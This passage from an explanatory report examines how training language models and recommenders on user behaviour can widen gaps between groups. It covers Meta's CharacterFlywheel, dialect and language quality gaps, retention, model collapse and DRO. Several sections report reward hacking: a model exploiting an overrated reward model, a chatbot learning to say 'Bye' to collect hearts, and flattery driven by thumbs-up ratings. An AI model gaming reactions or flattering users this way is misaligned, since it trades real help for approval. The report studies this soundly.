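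Rules that increase exposure or diversity give some users items that suit them less well. In the three-creator example, almost all of this loss in fit under the opportunity rule falls on the members of Audience 2 who see Creator 2. Other rules apply the same amount of diversity to everyone.

De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a rule of this second kind in their model of opinions, where recommendations pull readers toward 0 or 1. When the platform replaces 20% of its usual recommendations with random ones, the average recommendation for a reader on the high side is 0.9 instead of 1, so readers tend to gather around 0.9 and 0.1 instead of at the extremes. More random content brings the two sides closer together but lowers engagement. Choosing diverse items that still match a reader's other interests should reduce engagement less than choosing items at random.

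But the same amount of diversity may not suit everyone. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point at which more varied recommendations stop helping a user. They used offline replay, which tests a recommender on records of past behaviour rather than on live users. Their data were a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and 19 million plays by 1,000 listeners on the music service Last.fm.

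For each recommendation list, they measured how evenly the items were spread across categories and whether the list included the item the user chose next. They sorted the lists into levels from least to most varied. They considered a user saturated at the first level where the share of lists that included the chosen item did not rise.

On Last.fm, success fell steadily as variety increased for one standard personalized recommender, but rose and then levelled off for another. On MovieLens, success levelled off early for most methods. Many users in both datasets reached saturation at low levels of variety, and on MovieLens this was especially common among users with short histories. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that applying the same diversity rule to everyone could burden these users more.

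If so, diversity rules could harm the groups that some of those rules aim to protect. When a group has high turnover, many of its current members are newcomers with short histories. A rule that made their first recommendations less relevant might cause more of them to leave.

The method could produce the same pattern by chance, though. If greater variety raised the success rate from 10% at the first level to 15% at the second, a user with 200 lists at each level would show an increase more than 90% of the time. A user with only two lists at each level would usually have no successes at either, which counts as no increase. They would appear saturated at the second level 77% of the time, despite benefiting from the variety.

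Replay also counts an unfamiliar item as a failure if the user didn't choose it next, even if the user never had the chance to see it. Ayiku and colleagues used the variety that the recommenders happened to produce instead of applying a diversity rule. To find out whether newcomers tolerate less variety, a platform would have to randomly vary how diverse the recommendations are for both new and established users and see who comes back.

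## How language models are trained on their own users' behaviour

Besides the kind of data a recommender logs, such as clicks and viewing times, a chatbot's logs contain what people asked for, in their own words, and often a complaint when they didn't get it. Companies can train their next model on these conversations, and Meta has published an unusually detailed account of how it does so. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise engagement. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed at intervals of about a month.

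### From a conversation to a new model

Each cycle starts when Meta releases a model and logs millions of conversations with it, far more than Meta can train on. Software removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, discards near-duplicates, and samples from the rest under constraints. For example, at least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no single character may supply more than 3%.

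Annotators then read sampled conversations and choose the more engaging of two possible responses. They also chat with the characters themselves and rewrite poor responses. Meta uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which response an annotator would prefer:

probability of preferring response 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

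Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Users' own behaviour provides a second kind of score. Smaller models predict whether a user will continue the conversation within 10 minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. Annotators' preferences were the main reward. In the end, Meta kept only the predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, and used them only to help select training examples, although Nie and colleagues at one point call the predictions "auxiliary rewards".

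This selection step is called rejection sampling. A model writes several responses to each sampled message, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score is above a threshold. Meta trains a fresh copy of Llama 3.1, its general-purpose model, to imitate these and other examples, then makes small fixes for safety and style. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses to users' messages and becomes more likely to produce those that score well with the reward model based on annotators' choices. Training rewards only the next response, so the learner's horizon is a single reply.

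Finally, Meta runs an A/B test. It typically gives the new model to a random 10% of users and the current model to another 10%, and compares the two groups' engagement over seven days.

### Where the mix of users enters

Current users affect the next model first through the sampling of their conversations. Meta can adjust the sample by language and region to match either its original traffic or a preset target. Suppose Spanish speakers fall from 10% of conversations to 6%. Their share of the sample also falls to 6% if it matches traffic, but stays at 10% if that is the target. Nie and colleagues describe both options but do not say which one Meta used for language. A company can also set targets only for traits it can measure. Language and region are easy to log, but dialect and ethnicity usually are not.

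Other steps could shrink a badly served group's share further. One sampling criterion favours messages that the model interprets correctly and answers well, because they give clearer training signals. The threshold in rejection sampling could have a similar effect. For example, if a group sends 10% of messages, and the best response passes the threshold for 50% of them but 80% of everyone else's, the group's share of the training examples is 6.5%. But discarding near-duplicates should help people with unusual requests, and the reinforcement learning stage selects messages that are difficult for the model. The published results don't include each group's share before and after these steps, so the net effect is unknown.

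Using annotators as the main judges weakens the loop, because the annotators stay when users leave and stop sending messages. The annotators' choices also accumulate from one version to the next, while Meta rebuilds the rejection-sampling examples from the latest traffic each time. A group that left last year may therefore still have some influence on the reward model, but none on the newest examples.

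Annotators can't represent everyone's tastes. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of responses. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. When the test instead used the choice of one randomly selected annotator, accuracy was about 59% before training and at most 60% afterwards. Nie and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels. Some of the disagreement could also reflect real differences in what people enjoy, which a test limited to unanimous choices would miss.

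Meta has good reason to keep training on its users' latest messages. In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on messages sent to the newest model produced 10.6% more engagement depth (defined below) than training on messages sent to older versions. Reward models also quickly become less accurate on new data. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on that month's data, but only 56% to 58% of the time on data from the next three months, where guessing would score 50%.

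At one version per month, the gap in Hashimoto and colleagues' two-group example would double in about seven months. Cycles could become shorter if deployed models update continually as people use them, as *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes. The paper presents a method for reinforcement learning directly from user conversations.

### What a week of engagement can hide

Nie and colleagues measure the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The table shows how each changed from the previous model, and how often the reward model rated the new model's responses above the previous model's.

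| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user conversations | Preferred on internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

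Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both. Some of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

Version 12 had the best reward-model result on user conversations and the worst engagement result. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model overrated. They now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning, and write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit. But version 14 reached 68% in their own figures, and it had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the last two columns may be a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, although one failure is too little evidence to be sure.

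The A/B test caught version 12 because average engagement fell. It could easily miss a problem confined to one group. Suppose 950 majority users and 50 minority users are each active four days a week and send 40 messages with the old model. With the new model, majority users are each active 4.3 days and send 43 messages, while half the minority users stop using the product and the other half don't change their usage. Breadth rises by 4.6%, about as much as for version 11. Depth rises by 7%, partly because it excludes the people who quit.

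A large change in a small group's behaviour can fall within a test's margin of error. For version 13, the margin on breadth was about 0.6 percentage points either way. If a group that made up 1% of users had halved its activity, the average would have fallen by only 0.5%. Tests also exclude users who left before they began, so a group could shrink between tests even if every version beat the one before.

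*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, 2026) describes a system at Meta that predicts how a change to an assistant will affect engagement before any user sees it. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed effects and false alarms, was 81%, and it never predicted a change in the wrong direction. A company could use such predictions to choose the most promising changes for A/B tests, so other changes might never be tested. But the system learns from people who already use the assistant, so it may undervalue a change that would mainly bring back people who left.

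### The only results by group

Nie and colleagues give no engagement results by age, gender, region or language. The closest figure they report is how often the model replied in the user's language.

| | Version 13 | Version 14 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 58% | 92% | 98% |
| Hindi | 62% | 83% | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 45% | 90% | 87% |

Version 13 had the largest gain in depth of any version, but it often answered Spanish and Hindi speakers in the wrong language. A model can therefore do well on average while serving particular groups poorly. Earlier versions may have been just as bad for these speakers, so this doesn't show that version 13 made their service worse.

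Part of the problem was the reward model, which favoured English responses to Hindi messages. Meta collected additional preference data and failed replies from live conversations, and trained on both. On a set of difficult Hindi test cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. A developer can therefore interrupt the loop once it notices the problem, but it can only collect live failures from Hindi speakers who still use the product. The published results do not cover whether any Hindi speakers had already left because of the English replies.

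### Rewarding the heart emoji

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made users' reactions to the Meta AI chatbot part of the reward itself. Users can long-press a response and react with a heart, or "love", and about one response in a thousand receives one.

The researchers collected a million responses, including 100,000 with a heart, and trained a model to predict whether a response would get one. Across 10 earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The researchers then combined this prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments. They trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the prediction received.

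| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million responses. Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful and less helpful. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one conversation, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a farewell. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes repeated "Bye!" in reply after reply when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

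Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of responses with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-down responses was associated with 7% lower odds. These correlations support the link between poor service and departure for chatbot users in general, but not for any particular group.

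When a model is rewarded for users' reactions, the mix of users affects it more directly than in CharacterFlywheel, because people who leave no longer help define a good response. People who stay but rarely react also have little influence. If a group sends 10% of messages but uses hearts a fifth as often as everyone else, it supplies only about 2% of the hearts. Han and colleagues report the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They don't break down their results by who the users were. Someone who mainly wants help with tax forms would also get the cheerful tone and lower helpfulness.

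Nie and colleagues found similar distortions in thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to pass over a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, or to click at the end of a chat when the character was flattering them. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied with the type of conversation, so a model could score well by recognizing romantic role-play instead of judging quality. Nie and colleagues cite these problems and the failure of version 12 as reasons to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning.

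A 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI named a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one contributing factor (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*). This is direct evidence that some users' reactions can change a deployed model for everyone, but it doesn't show that the change drove any group away.

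### Who gives feedback

Users rarely rate responses. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 people used a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks and rated only 0.6% of its turns. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that these conversations may over-represent both very good and very bad experiences.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were more likely to click thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample, mostly young and 63% male, did not represent all ChatGPT users. About a third of the 78 respondents who had used none of the three feedback features didn't know they could. Frik and colleagues examined 32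 AI products and also found feedback features that were hard to find or unclearly worded.

Frequent users would have more influence on training even if everyone rated the same share of responses, because they see more responses. A group therefore loses influence when its members use the model less, even before any of them leave. People who have left can't use feedback buttons that appear only beside a response.

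Written complaints within a conversation are more common than ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages often contain negative feedback and rarely contain positive feedback, and it describes this feedback as a noisy signal for training. The feedback also leaves out people who give up after one bad answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, are more optimistic. They asked two models to improve responses that real users had complained about. When the models could see the complaint, the larger one fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53%, compared with 26%. But when only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.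 A company that relied on such a judge could discard real corrections.

Before the experiment, another AI model filtered the complaints, keeping only those that should apply to every future user who asked the same question. It kept 47.9%. The filter is meant to remove personal preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. It could also remove needs that a group shares but most users don't, such as a request to stop correcting a dialect.

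### What developers' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that six leading US developers all trained on users' chats by default, and that some offered no way to opt out. The developers' current terms differ in detail.

OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, users can keep future chats out of AI training by turning off "Keep activity". Sending feedback is an exception here too, and lets Google use up to 24 hours of recent chats.

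Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats in 2025. To keep using Claude, existing users had to choose whether to allow it (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Stanford (2025) describes this as training by default unless the user opts out. Users still had this choice in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it (Anthropic, *Is my data used for model training?*).

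Meta gives users less control. Its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), updated in March 2026, confirms that the company may train on messages people share with its AI features. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out. In November 2025, PolitiFact told readers that they could not opt out if they used Meta's chatbot.

These terms set out what companies may do with conversations, but they don't show how much each conversation affects a model. They also allow a group's data to shrink without anyone leaving the product. If members of one group worry more about privacy and opt out more often, the company has fewer of their conversations to learn from. The same can happen when people use a model mainly through an employer, since OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

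## Does training on user data widen gaps among language-model users?

Researchers have good evidence that chatbots give some groups worse answers. They have much less evidence that this drives people away or that their absence harms the next model.

### Which users get worse answers

In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers of an online shop whose service agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant had four tasks, such as changing an order or returning an item. A task counted as a success only if the shop's database ended up exactly right and the agent had given the customer all the necessary information.

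The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English (AAE). The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 8 percentage points among adults under 35 and 19 points among those 55 and over, although the oldest AAE group had only 22 people. Among participants under 35 in the other three countries, success rates ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, with no significant differences between countries.

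Developers often test such agents on simulated customers, played by another language model. The success rate with simulated customers differed from the rate with real people by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American English, so a company that tests only on simulated customers could easily miss the gap.

An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, traced part of a similar gap to questions that leave out the verb "to be". Speakers of AAE and Singaporean English can omit this verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, sent Rufus 720 questions in six varieties of English, some with typos or no punctuation. When questions about a specific product included the verb, Rufus got 6% of them wrong. When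 the same questions left it out, 69% of the time Rufus searched for other products instead of answering.

Software produced the dialect versions, and real speakers may drop the verb less often when they type to a shopping assistant. So the audit shows that Rufus handled certain sentences badly, but not how often AAE speakers ran into the problem. Such a specific fault should also be fairly easy to fix once a company knows about it.

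Non-native speakers face a related disadvantage. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of skill. They gave 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the answers on a five-point scale. For each aspect of the request, such as vocabulary or spelling, a one-point improvement on a four-point scale was associated with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most influential aspect was therefore associated with about the same gain as using a model 100 times larger.

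The models rarely copied misspellings into their answers, but badly organized requests tended to get badly organized answers. Some of the effect may not be due to the models. Requests at the lowest level of the content aspect were vague or off topic, which would make them harder for anyone to answer well.

Gaps between languages depend heavily on the model. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, using translations checked by bilingual medical experts. On questions with fixed answers, five proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text. Among the other nine models, the gap reached 26.8 points, for the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. Gemma-3-27B, also open-weight, had a gap of 9.7 points, although both models averaged about 65% across all languages.

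Strong models still struggle with some tasks in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate text through a sequence of languages and back. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource sequences.

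### When answers depend on who is asking

Models may also treat users differently without serving any one group consistently worse. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They added a question to the end of each conversation whose answer should not depend on who was asking, and had Llama 3 and Qwen3 answer it. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men.

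These differences did not all favour the same people. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users but were more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek medical care. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, but both models were less likely to tell women they qualified for government benefits. The largest average salary difference was only a little over $400.

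In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice, stating the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model ever refused to help. GPT-4 used words such as "might" and "could" more often with younger men than with older US-born women, but the highest average was only about one such word per answer. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each model and did not correct for the number of tests. About 11 of those 224 comparisons would look significant by chance alone.

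Results also vary between models. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that a Claude model of the time was less accurate for users described as less educated, while GPT-4 showed no significant difference. A slightly more cautious tone seems less likely to make someone leave than a shop's agent failing to process their return.

### Would people keep using the system?

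Hashimoto and colleagues used a text autocomplete system, which suggests the next word as someone types, to test how people react to worse service. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African American English (AAE) and Standard American English by estimating the writers' demographic group.

The autocomplete systems were bigram models, which predict each word from only the word before it. Hashimoto and colleagues prepared five versions of the training data, in which AAE made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. They trained 10 models, one on each version with average-loss training and one on each with DRO, which gives more weight to badly served cases.

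They then recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person copied out 10 tweets, all in one dialect, on a web keyboard with one of the 10 systems, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000 responses.

The researchers fitted curves to these responses to estimate satisfaction and retention for any mix of the two dialects. They put the estimates into their formula for group size and simulated many rounds of use and retraining.

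| AAE tweets | Average-loss training | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Retention rate | 70% | 85% |

Satisfaction and retention among Standard American English users were only slightly lower under DRO. In the simulation, DRO also led to more AAE users in the long run, and the groups differed more in size than in satisfaction because differences in retention compound. For example, if 1,000 people join each round, a group with 70% retention settles at about 3,300 users, while one with 85% retention settles at about 6,700, or twice as many.

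The experiment supports a link between bad predictions and people's stated willingness to return, but no one left. The researchers assigned the dialects, so someone copying AAE tweets may not have spoken AAE. Saying "yes" after a short paid task is also very different from using a keyboard every day. And if 70% of 50 people say yes, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, though combining several systems in one curve should reduce this.

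Participants' comments suggested that they valued correct suggestions more for slang than for common words. The training loss didn't reflect this preference, so a company that measured only prediction errors could misjudge which users were likely to leave.

Evidence from real chatbot conversations is less direct. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) compared users' expertise with the level of the answers they received. Users seemed less satisfied when the chatbot underestimated their expertise, especially on complex tasks, and they engaged more when the answer matched their level. These results are correlations, and they don't compare demographic groups. Both expertise and satisfaction were estimated by a language model from the conversation text, and it could misread people whose dialect it handles badly.

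Bad chatbot answers, like failed voice commands, can increase recorded use. Zhou and colleagues examined only the first answer to each request, and they note that less fluent users may need more messages than others to get the same result.

### Gaps in who uses chatbots

If bad answers drove people away, the worst-served groups might use chatbots least. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) summarizes studies showing that men have used language models more than women. The gap already existed four months after ChatGPT's release and was largest among younger people. Men also reported using the models more often.

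But non-users often gave reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the answers, such as knowing little about the tools, having ethical concerns and finding the conversations impersonal. Many of them may never have tried a chatbot. Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret, because internet access, prices, languages and jobs all affect who tries one.

When a group uses language models more, that doesn't prove the models serve it better. Zhou and colleagues describe non-native English speakers as a rapidly growing group of users, even though less fluent requests get worse answers. They cite Jialin Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-assisted writing was growing fastest among scientists who were less established or from non-English-speaking backgrounds. People who find it hard to write in English have more to gain from a chatbot, so they may keep using a mediocre one if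 the alternative is no help.

A growing group can also have a retention problem. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 majority users and 1,000 minority users. In one month, 10% of the majority users leave and 1,500 join, while 30% of the minority users leave and 500 join.

| | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of month | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Departures | 1,000 | 300 | – |
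| Newcomers | 1,500 | 500 | – |
| End of month | 10,500 | 1,200 | 10.3% |

The minority's share rises even though its members leave three times as fast as the majority's. If a popular new feature attracted minority users, the gap in use could close while the gap in quality stayed the same. To separate these effects, a company would need to track how long users from each group stay. Ideally, it would also give a random subset of them a better model and see whether more stayed.

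### Does losing a group's data harm the next model?

The autocomplete experiment is also relevant to the last link, because it varied how much of the training data was in each dialect. But the curves were fitted with isotonic regression, so a curve meant to rise with a group's share of the data could only rise or stay flat. The simulation therefore partly assumed that losing data makes service worse.

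Bigram models also make the conflict between dialects unusually severe. After "he", a speaker of Standard American English might write "is tired", while an AAE speaker might write just "tired". A bigram model predicts the next word from "he" alone, so it gives both speakers the same ranked suggestions. One answer has to serve two groups, much as in the −1/+1 example.

A modern language model can use the whole conversation. In De Timmerman's (2026) *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, the best of three model configurations identified features of AAE with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1. A model that can recognize a dialect doesn't have to give all its users the same answer, but it still needs enough examples to learn what the dialect's speakers mean and want.

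Losing the same proportion of its data matters more for a group that had little to begin with. In the formula by Rolf and colleagues, part of a group's risk shrinks as its own data grow. If that part is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the group's number of examples, halving the data raises that part by about 41%. This might be an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for a group with plenty of data, and from 10 to 14 for a group with little.

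Comparisons between languages fit this pattern only roughly. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that models tend to do better in African languages with more data, and that Wolof, which has little, is among the weakest. But in *HealMed*, accuracy in Thai, which counts as a lower-resource language, was 5.9 points below English, about the same gap as for Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5). The gap was 15.4 points for Swahili and 28.9 for Zulu.

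These comparisons also cover a different kind of data. Models learn languages mainly from websites, books and other existing text. If every Zulu speaker stopped using a chatbot, the next model could still learn from the same Zulu websites, but it would lose information about what Zulu speakers ask chatbots and which answers they find useful.

Meta's success in reducing wrong-language replies to Hindi speakers suggests that adding a group's data can help that group. Losing the same amount of data might not hurt the group as much, since the model may have learned much of the language earlier.

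A direct test would fine-tune identical copies of a current model, varying the share of conversations that come from one group, such as 10%, 5% and 1%. Keeping the total number of conversations fixed would show the effect of replacing the group's data with other people's. A second version could keep the number of conversations from the group fixed and add more from everyone else. If the model's results for the group got worse in that version too, the added data would be the cause.

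### When models train on their own writing

A gap can also grow even if no users leave. People publish text that language models wrote, and the next models may train on it. Training on user data can also expose a model to model-written text, because chat logs contain the model's replies as well as the users' messages. Meta's training cycle uses some of the model's highest-scoring responses as training examples.

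If a model uses a dialect less often than its training data does, its output can dilute the dialect in later training data. Suppose 10% of the original text is in a dialect, and each model uses the dialect 80% as often as its training text does. If each new model trains entirely on the previous model's output, the dialect's share of the training text falls to 8% after one round and 3.3% after five. If half of the training text in each round is fresh human writing, with the dialect still at 10%, the dialect's share of all the training text settles at about 8.3%.

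De Timmerman's study supports the first part of this argument. In it, models wrote the next turn for 100 short excerpts from recorded conversations with AAE speakers. All three configurations used less AAE than the human speakers did. The configuration best at identifying AAE features used the least AAE and produced the least varied text. Many users may want this, since an AAE speaker might not want a chatbot to imitate them, but it could leave later models with fewer examples of AAE to learn from.

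Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeated training on model-written text increases gender bias. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then compared three ways of continuing:

- Human text only: the model kept training on the original biographies.
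- Same model: the model wrote new biographies, trained on them, and repeated the process.
- Fresh model: the latest model wrote new biographies, but each round of training began with a fresh copy of the starting model.

The model wrote the new biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and wrote the rest, slightly more than half of the text. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies from one profession and wrote a complete new one.

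To measure bias, the researchers showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy on men's biographies and on women's. They combined these differences into one figure that gives extra weight to large gaps. The table shows this figure in percentage points. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text.

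| Round | Human text only | Same model, seeded | Same model, few-shot | Fresh model, seeded | Fresh model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

In every round with a comparison, the gap was larger after training on model-written text than after training on human text alone. In the same-model seeded version, some of the changes followed stereotypes. With "paralegal" as the alternative, the model recognized women attorneys 21 points less often than men at round 0 and 49 points less often by round 5. For nurses, with "physician" as the alternative, it recognized men less often than women, and the gap grew from 9 points to 43.

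Proskurina and colleagues call this pattern "fairness collapse" and argue that it appears before standard measures show serious damage. In the same-model seeded version, the gap rose by 2.7 points in the first round, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds. However, the researchers measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model should predict its own kind of writing well.

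MMLU scores fell later, from 42% to 34% after four rounds. They fell almost as far, to 35%, with only human text, so repeated training on biographies probably caused most of the decline. The fairness result is convincing because the gap did not grow in the human-only version.

Evidence that the bias keeps building is weaker. Much of the increase came in the first round, and later results went up and down. The gap for physicians in the same-model seeded version rose from 5 points to 44 and then fell to 12 in consecutive rounds. On CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, that version's preference for stereotypical sentences ended slightly lower than it started.

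In the same-model few-shot version, the gap returned almost to its starting size, but a gap can shrink when a model gets worse for everyone. The model's MMLU score had fallen to 25%, the level expected from random guessing, and its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

The experiment supports the claim that training a model on its own output can enlarge a bias it already has. But it measured how the model classified people in biographies, not how well it served male and female users. Results may differ for larger models or when training filters the output. Meta's reward model, for example, could remove biased responses or favour them, depending on what annotators preferred.

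Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human-written data prevented or limited model collapse, a general decline in quality. A company that trains on conversations gets much of its fresh human text from its users, so the two feedback loops can reinforce each other. In the dialect example, half of the training text in each round was fresh human writing, and the dialect's share of the training data settled at 8.3%. If enough of its speakers left to reduce the dialect from 10% to 5% of that fresh text, its share would settle at 4.2%.

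## Training methods that protect the worst-served group

When a model is trained to minimize average loss, a group that loses users also loses influence over the next model. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) weakens this connection by minimizing the loss under whichever reweighting of the data, within a set limit, makes that loss highest.

### How far the weights may move

One training method gives some requests more weight than others, with the weights averaging 1. It looks for the model whose loss is lowest under the weights that are worst for that model. With no other limit, the worst weights would put everything on the single request with the highest loss. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore limit the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (weight − 1)² over all requests.

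Suppose a minority accent supplies 20% of a speech recognizer's data. To count only that group's loss, the opponent would give its requests a weight of 5 and everyone else's a weight of 0. The divergence is then

0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4

If the limit, or radius, is at least 4, the opponent can choose these weights, so the highest loss it can reach is at least the minority's risk. A model that keeps this highest loss low therefore also keeps the minority's risk low. The same is true for every other group that makes up at least 20% of the data, including groups nobody at the company has thought of.

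Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius at

r = (1/α_min − 1)²

where α_min is the smallest share that any group might have. The company has to guess this number. For 20% the radius is 16, four times what the calculation above requires. The extra room lets the opponent put all the weight on as little as 1/17 of the data, so the bound also covers groups down to about 6%.

### The version used in training

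Searching through every possible set of weights would be slow. A standard result replaces the search with a formula that has one extra number, the threshold η:

C × √(average of [loss − η]₊²) + η, where C = √(2 × (1/α_min − 1)² + 1)

The brackets with a plus sign mean that any loss below the threshold counts as zero. The lowest value of the formula over all thresholds is an upper bound on every group's risk. For a smallest group of 20%, the multiplier C is √33, or about 5.7. (With the divergence as defined above, √17, or about 4.1, would be enough. A larger multiplier keeps the bound valid but can make it looser.)

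Suppose every majority request has a loss of 0.1 and every minority request a loss of 0.5, for an average of 0.18. The formula gives 1.13 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.81 at 0.3 and 0.5 at 0.5. Thresholds above 0.5 give higher values, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the minority's risk.

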